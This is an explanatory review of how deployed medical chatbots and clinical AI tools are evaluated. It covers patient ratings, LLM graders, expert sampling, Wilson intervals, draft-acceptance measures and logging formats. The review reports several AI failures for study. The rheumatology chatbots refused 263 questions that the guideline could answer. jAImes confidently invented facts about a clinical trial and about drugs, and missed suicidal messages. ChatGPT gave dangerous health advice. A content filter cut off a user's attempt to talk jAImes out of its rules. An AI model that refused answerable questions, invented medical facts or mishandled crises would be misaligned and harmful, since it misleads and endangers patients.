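A chatbot for a single disease may have only a few thousand conversations in its service log, so doctors can read a useful share of them. Doctors did this in two German studies from 2026, one on the ten rheumatology chatbots described at the start and the other on a chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease. Patients rated the chatbots very favourably in both studies, but only the Parkinson's researchers had specialists look for missed errors in a random sample of the conversations that their automated check had passed.

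### Patients' opinions of the rheumatology chatbots

Over five months, the rheumatology chatbots gave 6,291 replies in 1,534 conversations, with a median of three turns per conversation. Wilhelmi and colleagues report that users rated 2,671 of the replies (42.5%). In the general-purpose tools described earlier, users rated under 2% of responses. Recruitment probably explains much of the difference. Patients mostly heard of the chatbots through their rheumatologist, a clinic poster or a patient organisation, and they knew that researchers would use the data.

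Users liked 92.9% of the replies they rated. Without assumptions about the unrated replies, the share of all replies that users would have liked could be anywhere from 39.4% to 97.0%. If satisfied users were twice as likely to rate a reply as dissatisfied ones, about 87% of all replies would have satisfied the user.

Wilhelmi and colleagues also linked every reply to an optional survey, which 602 people completed. Their answers were less flattering than the likes:

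| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| The chatbot was easy to use | 84.6% |
| Its answers were easy to understand | 84.1% |
| It was a useful addition to existing patient information | 80.2% |
| The quality of its answers was at least acceptable | 75.1% |
| Its answers were trustworthy | 67.3% |
| It was preferable to a general internet search | 56.0% |

A third of survey respondents did not call the answers trustworthy, although only 7.1% of ratings were dislikes. The people who answered the survey may not be the ones who rated the answers, and a five-point scale lets people stay neutral, which a like button doesn't. People can also like a clear reply and still want a doctor to confirm it. An operator that counted only likes would miss this hesitation.

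About two-thirds of the users who pressed dislike (125 of 190) cited insufficient detail as the reason. The chatbots declined to answer 263 questions, and a rheumatologist who reviewed them found that the guideline contained answers to 45.

### Where the automated grader and the rheumatologists agreed

The researchers scored all 6,291 replies with gpt-oss:120b, a language model they could run on their own machines. It gave each reply a score from 1 to 3 on several qualities. Two experienced rheumatologists had already scored 100 randomly chosen replies, each without seeing the other's scores. The table shows how often the model gave the top score and how well it agreed with each doctor, measured by Gwet's AC2, a chance-corrected agreement coefficient for ordered scales.

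| Quality | Top grade, all replies | AC2 with each rheumatologist |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 95.3% | 0.91 and 0.96 |
| Correctness | 79.1% | 0.82 and 0.74 |
| Patient-centredness | 70.4% | 0.87 and 0.82 |
| Completeness | 63.7% | 0.81 and 0.68 |
| Adherence to the guideline | 45.0% | 0.38 (one doctor only) |
| Readiness for patients | 21.9% | 0.48 and 0.50 |

The model also graded how difficult each question was, but its grades barely agreed with the doctors' (0.15 and 0.19). The two doctors agreed with each other much more closely, with scores between 0.60 and 0.97 for agreement on every quality both graded.

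The model's grades were misleading on readiness for patients, which means roughly whether a patient could use the reply as it stood. The model gave its top grade to 21.9% of replies, whereas the doctors gave theirs to 93% and 86% of those they read. Most survey respondents also found the answers easy to understand. An operator that trusted the model's grades might have rewritten thousands of replies that patients had no trouble with.

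The figure for guideline adherence is also unreliable, because the model's ratings agreed only weakly with those of the one doctor who checked them. Even an accurate figure would be hard to interpret, because some replies were clinically sound but drew on the language model's general training, despite instructions to use only the guideline, while others, like the reply about JAK inhibitors, followed an outdated guideline.

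Correctness matters most for efficacy. The model classed 14.9% of replies as partly correct and 6.0% as incorrect, the grade for a major error with potential for harm. About 377 replies were graded incorrect, roughly twice the total number of dislikes. Even if every dislike had gone to an incorrect reply, about half of the incorrect replies would have received no dislike. Most of the dislikes were in fact complaints about detail. If the grades are even roughly right, patients' ratings were a poor way to find errors in these chatbots.

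However, the grades may not be reliable. A random sample of 100 replies would contain only about six incorrect ones, so the AC2 values for correctness mostly reflect agreement about correct replies. The researchers also appear to have used the same 100 replies to refine the model's instructions and to test it, which would make agreement higher than on new replies. The grades are also inconsistent with each other. Only 4.7% of replies got less than the top grade for safety, so at least 75 replies must have been graded both completely safe and wrong in a potentially harmful way.

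The model flagged 11 replies as potentially unsafe. Both rheumatologists confirmed one of them, which stated that patients could have cortisone injected under the skin during a flare. Nobody knows how many unsafe replies the model missed. If one reply in 500 were unsafe, the 100 the doctors graded would probably contain none, so the high AC2 for safety is almost no evidence that the model recognises dangerous replies. Wilhelmi and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a test on a sample chosen to include more unsafe replies.

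### jAImes and the four parts of CARE-LLM

In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026) checked some of the conversations that their automated grader had passed. They studied jAImes, a free chatbot on the website of the German patient foundation Parkinson Stiftung. One language model composes answers from 221 selected documents, and a second talks to the user and adds explanations and safety messages. It is instructed not to diagnose, recommend doses or change treatment. If a user mentions suicide or a sudden deterioration, it is supposed to stop giving advice and direct the user to emergency services.

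The study covers all 2,035 conversations (6,146 turns) from the 129 days between 11 November 2025 and 20 March 2026. The operators kept the models, instructions and documents fixed, so all the results are for one version of the chatbot. Users gave feedback in 13.1% of conversations, and 88.7% of their 337 ratings were positive. Twelve of the 38 negative ratings came from two unusually long conversations, so a couple of frustrated users could noticeably change the share of positive ratings.

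The researchers call their review method CARE-LLM, short for Conversation-level AI Real-world Evaluation. It has four parts.

**Automated triage.** After the 129 days, a language model that was not part of jAImes reviewed every conversation. It rated 1,803 (88.6%) as good, 224 (11.0%) as partially adequate and 8 (0.4%) as inadequate. Most of the partially adequate ones had a gap in the documents, such as no information on local self-help groups. The model also flagged 212 conversations for human review. Lange and colleagues describe this model as independent, but Mistral makes both it and the model that composed jAImes's answers, so the two could share some gaps in medical knowledge.

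**Expert review.** Users had given negative feedback in 28 conversations, 16 of which the triage had also flagged, so there were 224 to read. Lange read them all and passed 45 to two neurologists, who judged 40 to be non-critical and confirmed five critical events:

- jAImes gave false information about a clinical trial and its lead researcher's current institution. The user gave negative feedback.
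- A content filter cut off a conversation that looked like an attempt to talk the model out of its rules.
- In three conversations, a user expressed suicidal thoughts and jAImes did not respond as intended.

**Sampling.** The two neurologists then read a random sample of 100 of the 1,803 conversations that triage had rated good, 50 each. They marked five as containing a critical safety issue and, after discussing them, confirmed four. jAImes had inappropriately recommended memantine for dementia in Parkinson's disease, misstated how long a slow-release form of levodopa (the main Parkinson's drug) lasts, recommended amantadine for tremor although it is not a first-choice drug, and mistaken a levodopa preparation for selegiline, a different medicine.

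The researchers sorted the failures by cause and matched each group to a remedy: better documents and clearer statements of uncertainty for factual errors, revised safety instructions and tests with hostile prompts for manipulation, and an audit of the emergency procedure for mishandled emergencies.

Lange and colleagues put the four sampled errors in the same class as the false information about the trial, because in each case jAImes confidently filled a gap in what it had retrieved. They conclude that the sample turned up no new kind of failure. That is true of the cause but understates what the sample added, since all four errors were about medicines and expert review of the flagged conversations had confirmed no medication errors. The triage model seems to have been reasonably good at detecting distress and odd behaviour, which are visible in the text, and worse at detecting errors that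 only someone who knows the drugs would catch.

### What four errors in 100 conversations imply

Four errors in 100 conversations is a rate of 4%, but another random sample could easily have contained two or seven. A confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the sample. The simplest interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error measures how much the rate varies from sample to sample. Here that gives 0.2% to 7.8%. But this method works badly for rare events. If the neurologists had found no errors, it would give an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 100 conversations without errors can't prove that the others had none.

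Lange and colleagues used the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem by calculating the standard error from each candidate true rate instead of from the observed share. If p̂ is the observed share, n the sample size and z = 1.96, the interval contains every true rate p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

p = [p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

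With p̂ = 0.04 and n = 100, the interval runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. At a rate of 4%, about 72 of the 1,803 conversations that triage rated good would have a critical error, and the interval gives a range of 28 to 177. The calculation treats conversations as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if one person asked about the same drug in several of them. Reading 400 conversations and finding the same 4% would have narrowed the interval to about 2.5% to 6.4%.

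Lange and colleagues call the 4% a "conditional false-negative rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of passed conversations that contained a failure. A false-negative rate is usually the share of failures that the check passed, and that could be far higher. If there were 72 failures among the conversations rated good, and the five confirmed by expert review were the only others, the triage would have missed 72 of 77 failures, or 94%.

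That calculation is only an illustration. Lange and colleagues give no total number of critical events and warn against adding the two counts, because they come from different groups of conversations. The neurologists also read every sampled conversation but only those flagged conversations that Lange had passed on, so they may have judged the sample more thoroughly. Still, it would be a serious error to read the 4% as meaning that the triage caught 96% of failures.

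The sample also contained no mishandled suicidal messages. By the same formula, zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%, or about 67 of the 1,803 conversations, so the sample is weak evidence that the triage had found all such messages.

### The suicidal message that jAImes missed

In two of the three conversations about suicide, jAImes gave emergency contacts, but the neurologists judged its responses inadequate. In the third, a user expressed suicidal thoughts shortly after a diagnosis of Parkinson's disease, and jAImes offered no crisis contacts or direct support, although its instructions covered exactly this situation. Clinicians had tested it informally for about six months before the launch and found none of the failures that the study later confirmed.

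Nobody monitored the conversations as they happened. The triage ran only once, after the 129 days, so a message from the first week would have gone unflagged for about four months. By then no one could have contacted the user, because jAImes doesn't record who its users are. Lange and colleagues reconsidered this anonymity after finding the conversation but kept it, arguing that people disclose stigmatised problems more readily when they are anonymous. That is a reasonable argument for not storing names but a much weaker one for running the triage only once, since even a daily check of anonymous conversations could have led to an earlier repair and protected later users.

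The operators strengthened the crisis instructions on 21 and 22 March 2026. When they gave the new version the same conversation, it responded as intended. They had also changed other parts of the system, including the model that composes the answers, so the test shows only that this one failure is gone. The 4% describes the earlier version, so a current figure would require another sample.

### Doctors who read every message

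Alan, a French health insurer, avoided missing any conversations by having doctors read them all. In *Conversational Medical AI*, Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues (2024) describe Mo, an assistant that Alan added to a chat service where members ask general practitioners (GPs) medical questions. A GP had to review each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes and could hide a message or take over. At the end, the GP reviewed the whole conversation and wrote to the patient.

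Over three weeks in autumn 2024, Mo completed 298 conversations. The GPs rated 95% of them good or excellent. Of Mo's 1,265 messages, they rated 45 as poor and hid three. They judged no conversation dangerous overall, though they marked one as containing potentially dangerous inaccuracies. With a sample this size, the true rate of dangerous conversations could still be as high as about 1.3%, so a service with 10,000 conversations might have over a hundred. Mo's task was easier than jAImes's because it left 41% of conversations to people, including those with signs of mental distress, and the study excluded conversations with attached documents or pictures. Alan compared patients' satisfaction with and without Mo in a randomised experiment, which belongs with the other experiments on users.

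The three studies differ in what people read, when they read it and who they were:

| Chatbot | What people read | When | Who read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatology chatbots | 100 random replies, 11 replies flagged as unsafe and 263 refusals | Afterwards | Rheumatologists |
| jAImes | 224 conversations with a flag or negative feedback, and 100 rated good | Afterwards | Lange, then two neurologists |
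| Mo | Every message and all 298 completed conversations | Within 15 minutes | Alan's own GPs |

Lange and colleagues took the most care to keep their reviewers independent. One author owns the company that built jAImes, and another is president of the foundation that operates it, so neither judged conversations. The two neurologists who did had no financial or governance tie to either organisation, but they work in the same hospital department as the foundation's president. Lange designed the review method and alone decided which 179 of the 224 conversations the neurologists would not see.

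The other two studies were less independent. The rheumatology chatbots' software comes from an organisation that employs at least one of the study's authors, although the doctors graded their 100 replies before the automated grades existed. Mo's reviewers were responsible for the conversations they graded, and five of the study's six authors held stock options in Alan. These ties don't make the results wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to the specific errors the reviewers found than to their overall approval.

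None of the three studies measured what happened to patients' health, so nobody knows whether anyone acted on the advice about memantine. Many developers publish even less. Wilhelmi and colleagues mention LupusGPT, a multilingual chatbot for people with lupus whose development was led by patients. It attracted users in many countries, but its developers did not report systematic data on patients' acceptance or a structured assessment of its answers. *Readability of Chatbot Responses in Prostate Cancer and Urological Care* sorted 231 patients' conversations by topic and found that questions about follow-up were the most common (18.6%). These counts could help a clinic improve its leaflets, but they don't show whether the chatbot's answers were right.

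### Test calls and patient calls at Hippocratic AI

A much larger review comes from Hippocratic AI, whose voice agent, Polaris, phones patients about matters such as appointments and test results. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage review of more than 307,000 calls. Clinicians flagged concerns, the company's nurses checked them, and physicians decided the difficult cases. The share of calls with correct medical advice rose from about 80% in an early version to 99.38% in Polaris 3.0.

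Lange and colleagues treat Hippocratic AI's testing as one of the closest comparisons to their own work, but the callers were not patients. Hippocratic AI described the conversations as "test calls" by clinicians it had hired. Its *Clinical Research* page calls them "real patient calls", but the company's later paper contradicts this. *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the testing took place before deployment and that clinicians talked to the agent themselves. A nurse playing a patient can recognise wrong advice immediately, which is an advantage over patients' ratings. But a nurse may not mishear, ramble or leave out the important symptom as an ill person would.

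Mukherjee and colleagues also report a clinical safety score of 99.9% across more than 10 million calls with real patients, compared with 81% for human clinicians by the same measure. With a gap that large, the test may have suited the software's scripted tasks better than it suited people. The company also reports that the share of calls the agent passed to a human fell from 3.4% in June 2025 to 0.77% in August. This could mean fewer needless transfers or more missed emergencies, and checking calls that the agent did not pass on would help show which. The paper reports a very low error rate for these decisions, but its description of retrospective review lists transcripts, logs and incident reports and does not mention a random sample of calls that had passed every check.

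Satisfaction ratings from these calls can depend heavily on which patients give them. At WellSpan Health, an American hospital group, Polaris tried to phone 11,000 women and men with normal mammogram results. It reached 46% of them, and 25% completed the conversation. Average satisfaction was above 9 out of 10, but the ratings presumably came mainly from people who stayed on the line. In a trial of coaching before colonoscopies, 31% of 1,627 patients completed a conversation, and 460 gave ratings averaging 8.65.

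### Health questions put to general chatbots

Far more people take health questions to general-purpose chatbots than to specialised ones. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) analysed over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January 2026. They used a language model to sort the conversations into 12 categories and checked its labels against human experts' labels. Roughly one in five conversations concerned the user's own symptoms or conditions. The data came only from consumer accounts, according to *Chatbot health use reveals personal and practical needs*. The study describes what people asked but does not assess the safety of the answers.

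Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, looked more closely at how people ask health questions. They extracted 11,000 health conversations from public collections and analyzed them using a scheme that clinicians had helped design. They found users leaving out relevant context and asking leading questions. Someone who writes "this rash is just an allergy, isn't it?" invites the chatbot to agree, and may well click thumbs-up if it does.

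Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, tried to measure safety itself. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export and donate their entire chat histories. Software on the users' devices removed names and other identifiers before the donation. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 were about health. An automated grader, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The researchers gave each conversation the score of its worst reply and called scores of 3 or below high-risk.

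By this measure, between 20.6% and 26.3% of health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country. The rate was higher for questions about a specific condition and its care (40% to 48%) than for general health information (8% to 12%). More than half of the users with health conversations had at least one high-risk conversation. Common faults included failing to refer people to a doctor and giving doses of prescription drugs without precautions. In one case, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease.

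Complete histories also let the researchers account for what users had revealed about their health in earlier conversations, which an anonymous log like jAImes's does not allow. They compiled this information into a profile for each of 5,657 conversations and had the grader score the replies again with it. Advice to fast, for example, may be harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone who mentioned an ulcer a month before. With the profile, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed acceptable were rated high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed the most.

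Part of that rise may come from the grader's instructions. Under them, the grader could take off a point for a vulnerable user, which is enough to move a conversation from 4 to 3, into the high-risk group. It could also add a point for a user with strong resources. But a one-point adjustment can't explain the 12.5% to 14.9% of conversations that lost three points or more, so the finding that context matters seems sound even if the exact size of the effect is doubtful.

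The overall rate of about one in five is less certain, because no clinician checked the grades. One author read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each, but this is a weak test, since a reader looking for the reason behind a bad grade will usually find one. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that any risky replies the grader missed would make their estimate too low. False alarms would make it too high, and they were common when specialists checked the German chatbots. The neurologists dismissed 40 of the 45 jAImes conversations that reached them, and the two rheumatologists both confirmed only one of 11 flagged replies. Those specialists were looking for more serious problems than a score of 3 implies, so their false-alarm rates can't be applied directly to this estimate.

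Scoring a conversation by its worst reply also makes long conversations look riskier. If each reply independently had a 3% chance of a high-risk score, 9% of three-reply conversations would be high-risk, compared with 26% of ten-reply ones. This could affect the study's finding that the high-risk rate rose with each main ChatGPT model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest longer conversations and fewer refusals by newer models as possible reasons for the rise. Comparing the models reply by reply would help separate a real decline in safety from the effect of longer conversations.

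## Tools used by clinicians: ratings, edits and links to patient records

Unlike patients, who usually act on a chatbot's advice where the operator can't see, doctors and nurses mostly act inside the hospital's own software, by sending a message, ordering a test or prescribing a drug. The service log can therefore show whether a clinician accepted, edited or ignored a suggestion, and the hospital can link the log to the patient's record to find out what happened next.

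Earlier tools for hospital staff recorded much less. *Answering Hospital Caregivers' Questions at Any Time* (Daniel, de Chevigny and colleagues, 2022) describes a French pharmacy chatbot that gave prepared answers to questions such as whether a nurse may crush a particular tablet. Twenty staff members tested it in 214 conversations and could click thumbs up or down after each one. The chatbot scored 76% on the 146 conversations that the testers didn't abandon. Counting the abandoned conversations as failures would lower the score to 52%. The ratings also couldn't show whether staff then gave drugs correctly.

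### What acceptance and editing measure

Each of the newer measures has its own weakness.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Use rate | Share of drafts or suggestions that clinicians use | A clinician may take an idea from a draft and still write a new reply |
| Unedited share | Share of used drafts that clinicians send unchanged | The draft may be good, or the clinician may not have read it |
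| Edit distance | Smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the draft into the final text | Correcting 5 mg to 50 mg takes one keystroke, while rewriting a greeting takes dozens |
| Alert response | Share of alerts after which the clinician changes something | The change may satisfy the software without improving care |
| Linked outcome | What the patient's record later shows, such as a test result or a hospital admission | The patient might have had the same outcome without the tool |

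The share of drafts sent unedited is the easiest measure to misread. Suppose two hospitals each send patients 1,000 drafts, and clinicians edit only to correct errors. In the first hospital, 100 drafts contain an error and clinicians correct all of them. In the second, 200 contain an error and clinicians correct half. Both logs show 900 unedited drafts, but 100 of those in the second hospital contain an error.

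To tell the two hospitals apart, someone has to check a random sample of the unedited drafts, much as the neurologists in the CARE-LLM review read conversations that the automated triage had passed. The log can also help, because a draft that a clinician sent two seconds after opening it probably went unread. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a chatbot at Duke that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and links every claim to its source in the record. A hospital could count how often clinicians open such links, although a clinician who already knows the patient may not need to open them.

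### Draft replies at the University of Colorado

Between September 2023 and March 2024, the University of Colorado's health system had GPT-4 draft replies to messages that patients sent to nine clinics. English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024) report in *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* that staff used 12% of the drafts (2,596 of 21,323). Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

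The drafts varied a lot. One patient asked about "knuckle swallow in the morning", and the model correctly interpreted this as swelling and connected it with the rheumatoid arthritis in the patient's last clinic note. When another patient described a yellowish liquid trickling from one nostril, the draft mentioned a possible leak of cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain, and recommended an appointment as soon as possible. That reply might have suited a neurosurgery clinic, but the model had no information about what kind of clinic it was writing for.

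The survey results differed sharply by profession. Eleven of 12 nurses said that the tool helped them reply more quickly, compared with 7 of 14 medical assistants and 20 of 43 clinicians (doctors and advanced practice clinicians). Eight of the 12 nurses thought the risk of giving incorrect information was minimal, compared with 12 of the 43 clinicians. English and colleagues suggest roughly that nurses received simpler messages, but nurses may also have noticed fewer errors. Earlier studies found that primary care nurses disliked such tools, so the Colorado nurses may not be typical.

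Only five of the 43 clinicians agreed that drafts rarely needed significant edits. This reflects poorly on the drafts, but it is mildly reassuring that clinicians who thought a draft needed work had presumably read it.

The team also changed the instructions to the model in response to feedback. It asked for shorter replies and added the assessment and plan from the receiving clinician's last note, which made some drafts more useful. The 12% is therefore an average across several versions of the tool. An operator that stores the version with every draft can calculate a use rate for each version. But neither these rates nor a survey of the same staff measures how many errors staff missed in the drafts they sent.

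### Alerts at Penda Health in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model to check clinicians' work, not to draft it. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. The first version of the tool, AI Consult, gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

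In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied a second version that runs automatically. Whenever a clinical officer finishes typing in an important field, such as diagnosis or medications, GPT-4o reads the notes so far and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that the officer can choose to open, and red produces a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. OpenAI funded the study and employs several of its authors.

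Suppose an officer prescribes an antibiotic that the patient doesn't need, and the tool returns red. If the officer removes the drug, the tool checks the notes again and will probably return green or yellow. If the officer acknowledges the alert but changes nothing, the final colour is red. Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the final colour was red for at least one part of the notes.

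Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. For the other half it ran the tool in "shadow mode", logging the alerts without showing them, to show how often clinicians would have corrected a problem unprompted. At first the alerts made little difference, with a left-in-red rate of 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda then made the software faster, coached the clinicians and told each of them their own rate and how they ranked against colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who didn't.

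That drop might reflect better care, or clinicians might have learned to word their notes to get a better response from the model. Penda had made the measure a target, which made the second explanation more likely. Korom and colleagues therefore had 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rate the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The physicians, who didn't know about the tool, scored history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

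Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the tool's final verdict on treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. Diagnosis and history showed the same pattern, but for investigations the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. Even for treatment, a green verdict was therefore only weak evidence that physicians would find no error.

Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors over the main study period. There was one fewer visit with a treatment error for every 14 visits. The two treatment figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

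When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether there was an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). The kappa paradox described earlier does not explain the low kappa for treatment ratings well, because neither verdict was much more common than the other. But random disagreement of this kind usually makes a real difference between groups look smaller, so it is unlikely to have produced the benefit.

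The physicians saw only the notes, which is a more serious problem. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes had a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. An officer who gave good advice but didn't write it down would look worse than one who did both. When two OpenAI models graded the same kind of notes, the measured reduction in treatment errors was larger (19% and 22%) than when physicians graded them. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an effect of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it, because the clinicians had also been trying to satisfy a language model.

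Clinicians rated 12.5% of the tool's 155,450 responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were thumbs-up. Thumbs-down made up about 13% of ratings in the first two weeks and 4% to 7% in later weeks. The ratings thus reflected the tool's early problems, but clinicians have little reason to click thumbs-down when the tool misses an error and shows a green tick.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits, but only about 39% answered. Of those who did, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool's help were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

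Patients' later behaviour was also a misleading sign of prescribing quality. Only 7.9% of patients given inappropriate medication sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate medication. Some patients may expect an antibiotic and go to another provider when a clinician rightly refuses one. An operator that counted every patient who went elsewhere as a failure would therefore penalise good prescribing.

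### A randomised trial of patients' health

Between April and July 2025, a mostly different group of researchers tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, though some of the authors work at Penda. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports on 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, about half of whom had the tool. Experts decided which patients' treatment had failed within 14 days.

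Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the groups were unevenly distributed across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and only 9% in the group without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). Agweyu and colleagues estimate a plausible effect of between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

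Expert review was more favorable to the tool. Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that they considered the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with the tool. Median patient satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in both groups, which isn't surprising, since patients never saw the software.

It is unclear why better notes did not lead to a detectable improvement in health. Penda's standards were already fairly high, and the 14-day follow-up may have missed slow benefits. Failures were also rarer than the researchers had expected. They estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one clinician credits AI Consult with helping her catch a child's condition that she says she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the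 child may need surgery. A few such cases could matter enormously to the families without visibly changing an average over 9,000 patients.

The trial also shows that acceptance rates can be misleading. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Yet the experts considered the clinician's decision justified in only 28.4% of cases. Even if all 232 refusals were among the 716 unjustified decisions, the other 484 involved following the advice at least partly. An operator that counted partial responses as acceptance would report a rate of 77%, which would greatly overstate how often clinicians responded well.

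One way to avoid relying on notes is to have a second clinician see the same patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) did this at two Nigerian clinics in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*. Health workers wrote a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model, so the researchers had the plans from before and after the feedback. Physicians at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, and judged the plans without knowing which came before the feedback and which came after. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided a further check. This approach costs far more than reading notes, but a blood test can reveal a wrong diagnosis even when the notes are detailed.

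### Monitoring at Stanford and a note-taking tool

The Scout paper names ChatEHR, Stanford Medicine's chatbot for questions about patient records, as Scout's closest published counterpart. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Stanford researchers, studied a system of this type at an unnamed academic medical centre. Between September 2025 and April 2026, staff rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, used the system often but seldom rated it. Nurses and staff in primary care and on inpatient wards were much more likely to leave ratings.

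The ratings were far more negative than at Penda. The study's accuracy figures imply that about 39% of the ratings in its test period were thumbs-down. Unell and colleagues call a thumbs-down a "rejection" and point out that it doesn't necessarily mean an error. A doctor may reject an accurate summary because it is too long or leaves out what the doctor's specialty needs.

They trained a simple statistical model to predict whether a user would reject the chatbot's answer before it was written. The model used the question, the user's profession and department, and which of two language models would answer. Over 19 weeks, they tested it on each week's ratings, then added those ratings to its training data. Given two questions, one with a rejected answer and one with an accepted answer, it assigned the higher risk to the first about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it used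 only the question, the figure was about 62%.

Ratings varied with the user's profession and department. A hospital's positivity rate could fall simply because a more demanding department started using the chatbot, so it would be sensible to report the rate separately for each profession and department. The predictions are also based on people who leave ratings, so they may not reflect what residents think.

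Stanford Health Care has a broader framework for deciding when to update, modify or withdraw an AI system. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) organises it around system integrity, performance and impact, and links monitoring to specific actions to take when a system goes wrong. Presumably, for a records chatbot, a broken connection to the laboratory database would be an integrity problem, and wrong answers from complete data would be a performance problem. Impact is the hardest of the three to establish, as the Kenyan trial shows.

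Comments are often easier to act on than ratings. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes Hyperscribe, which listens to consultations and updates the patient's chart. One clinician complained that it had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The developers traced this to vague instructions about who was speaking, so they rewrote those instructions and switched to better speech-recognition software. Complaints of this kind then fell sharply.

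Over three months, the share of clinicians' comments that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%. But there were only 107 comments, and clinicians may stop reporting a fault once they learn to work around it. In separate tests of seven versions, the median score stayed at about 84% through several rounds of changes to instructions and structure, then rose to 95% when the developers adopted newer language models. Some of the improvement users noticed may therefore have come from better models and not from fixes prompted by their comments. Several authors, including the lead author, work for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe.

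### MedLog, a common format for medical AI

Each of these projects designed its own log, which makes their results hard to compare. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, October 2025) proposed a standard format called MedLog, modelled on syslog, the format in which computers and network devices have long recorded events. Every time software calls a medical AI model, MedLog creates a record with nine fields.

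Suppose a patient writes that her ankles have swollen since she started taking amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug. A language model drafts a reply telling her to keep taking the tablets and rest with her feet up. A nurse adds an offer of an appointment and sends the message.

| Field | Contents in this invented case | When the software adds it |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Record number, time and version of the MedLog format | At the start |
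| Model instance | The exact model version, with a link to its documentation | At the start |
| User identity | The inbox software that called the model, and the nurse it was working for | At the start |
| Target identity | The patient's record number | At the start |
| Inputs | The instructions, the patient's message and her last clinic note | At the start |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Passages that the system retrieved from her record | While the model runs |
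| Outputs | The draft reply | When the model finishes |
| Outcomes | The message the nurse sent; an appointment three days later, where a doctor changed the drug; no swelling after a month | Minutes to weeks later |
| User feedback | A thumbs-down and the comment "should offer an appointment" | When the nurse gives it |

The software builds the record in stages, so it can log a call that fails and add an outcome that arrives late. The example also shows why the record must include the nurse's edit. Without it, an analyst would see a good outcome beside the model's draft and might credit the model, although the draft would have left the patient on the drug that was probably causing the problem.

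A 2026 revision of the paper describes four deployments, none of which logged a chatbot. The one in San Diego logged a language model that answered questions for a report on the quality of sepsis care.

| Place | What the system does | Records | One finding |
|---|---|---|---|
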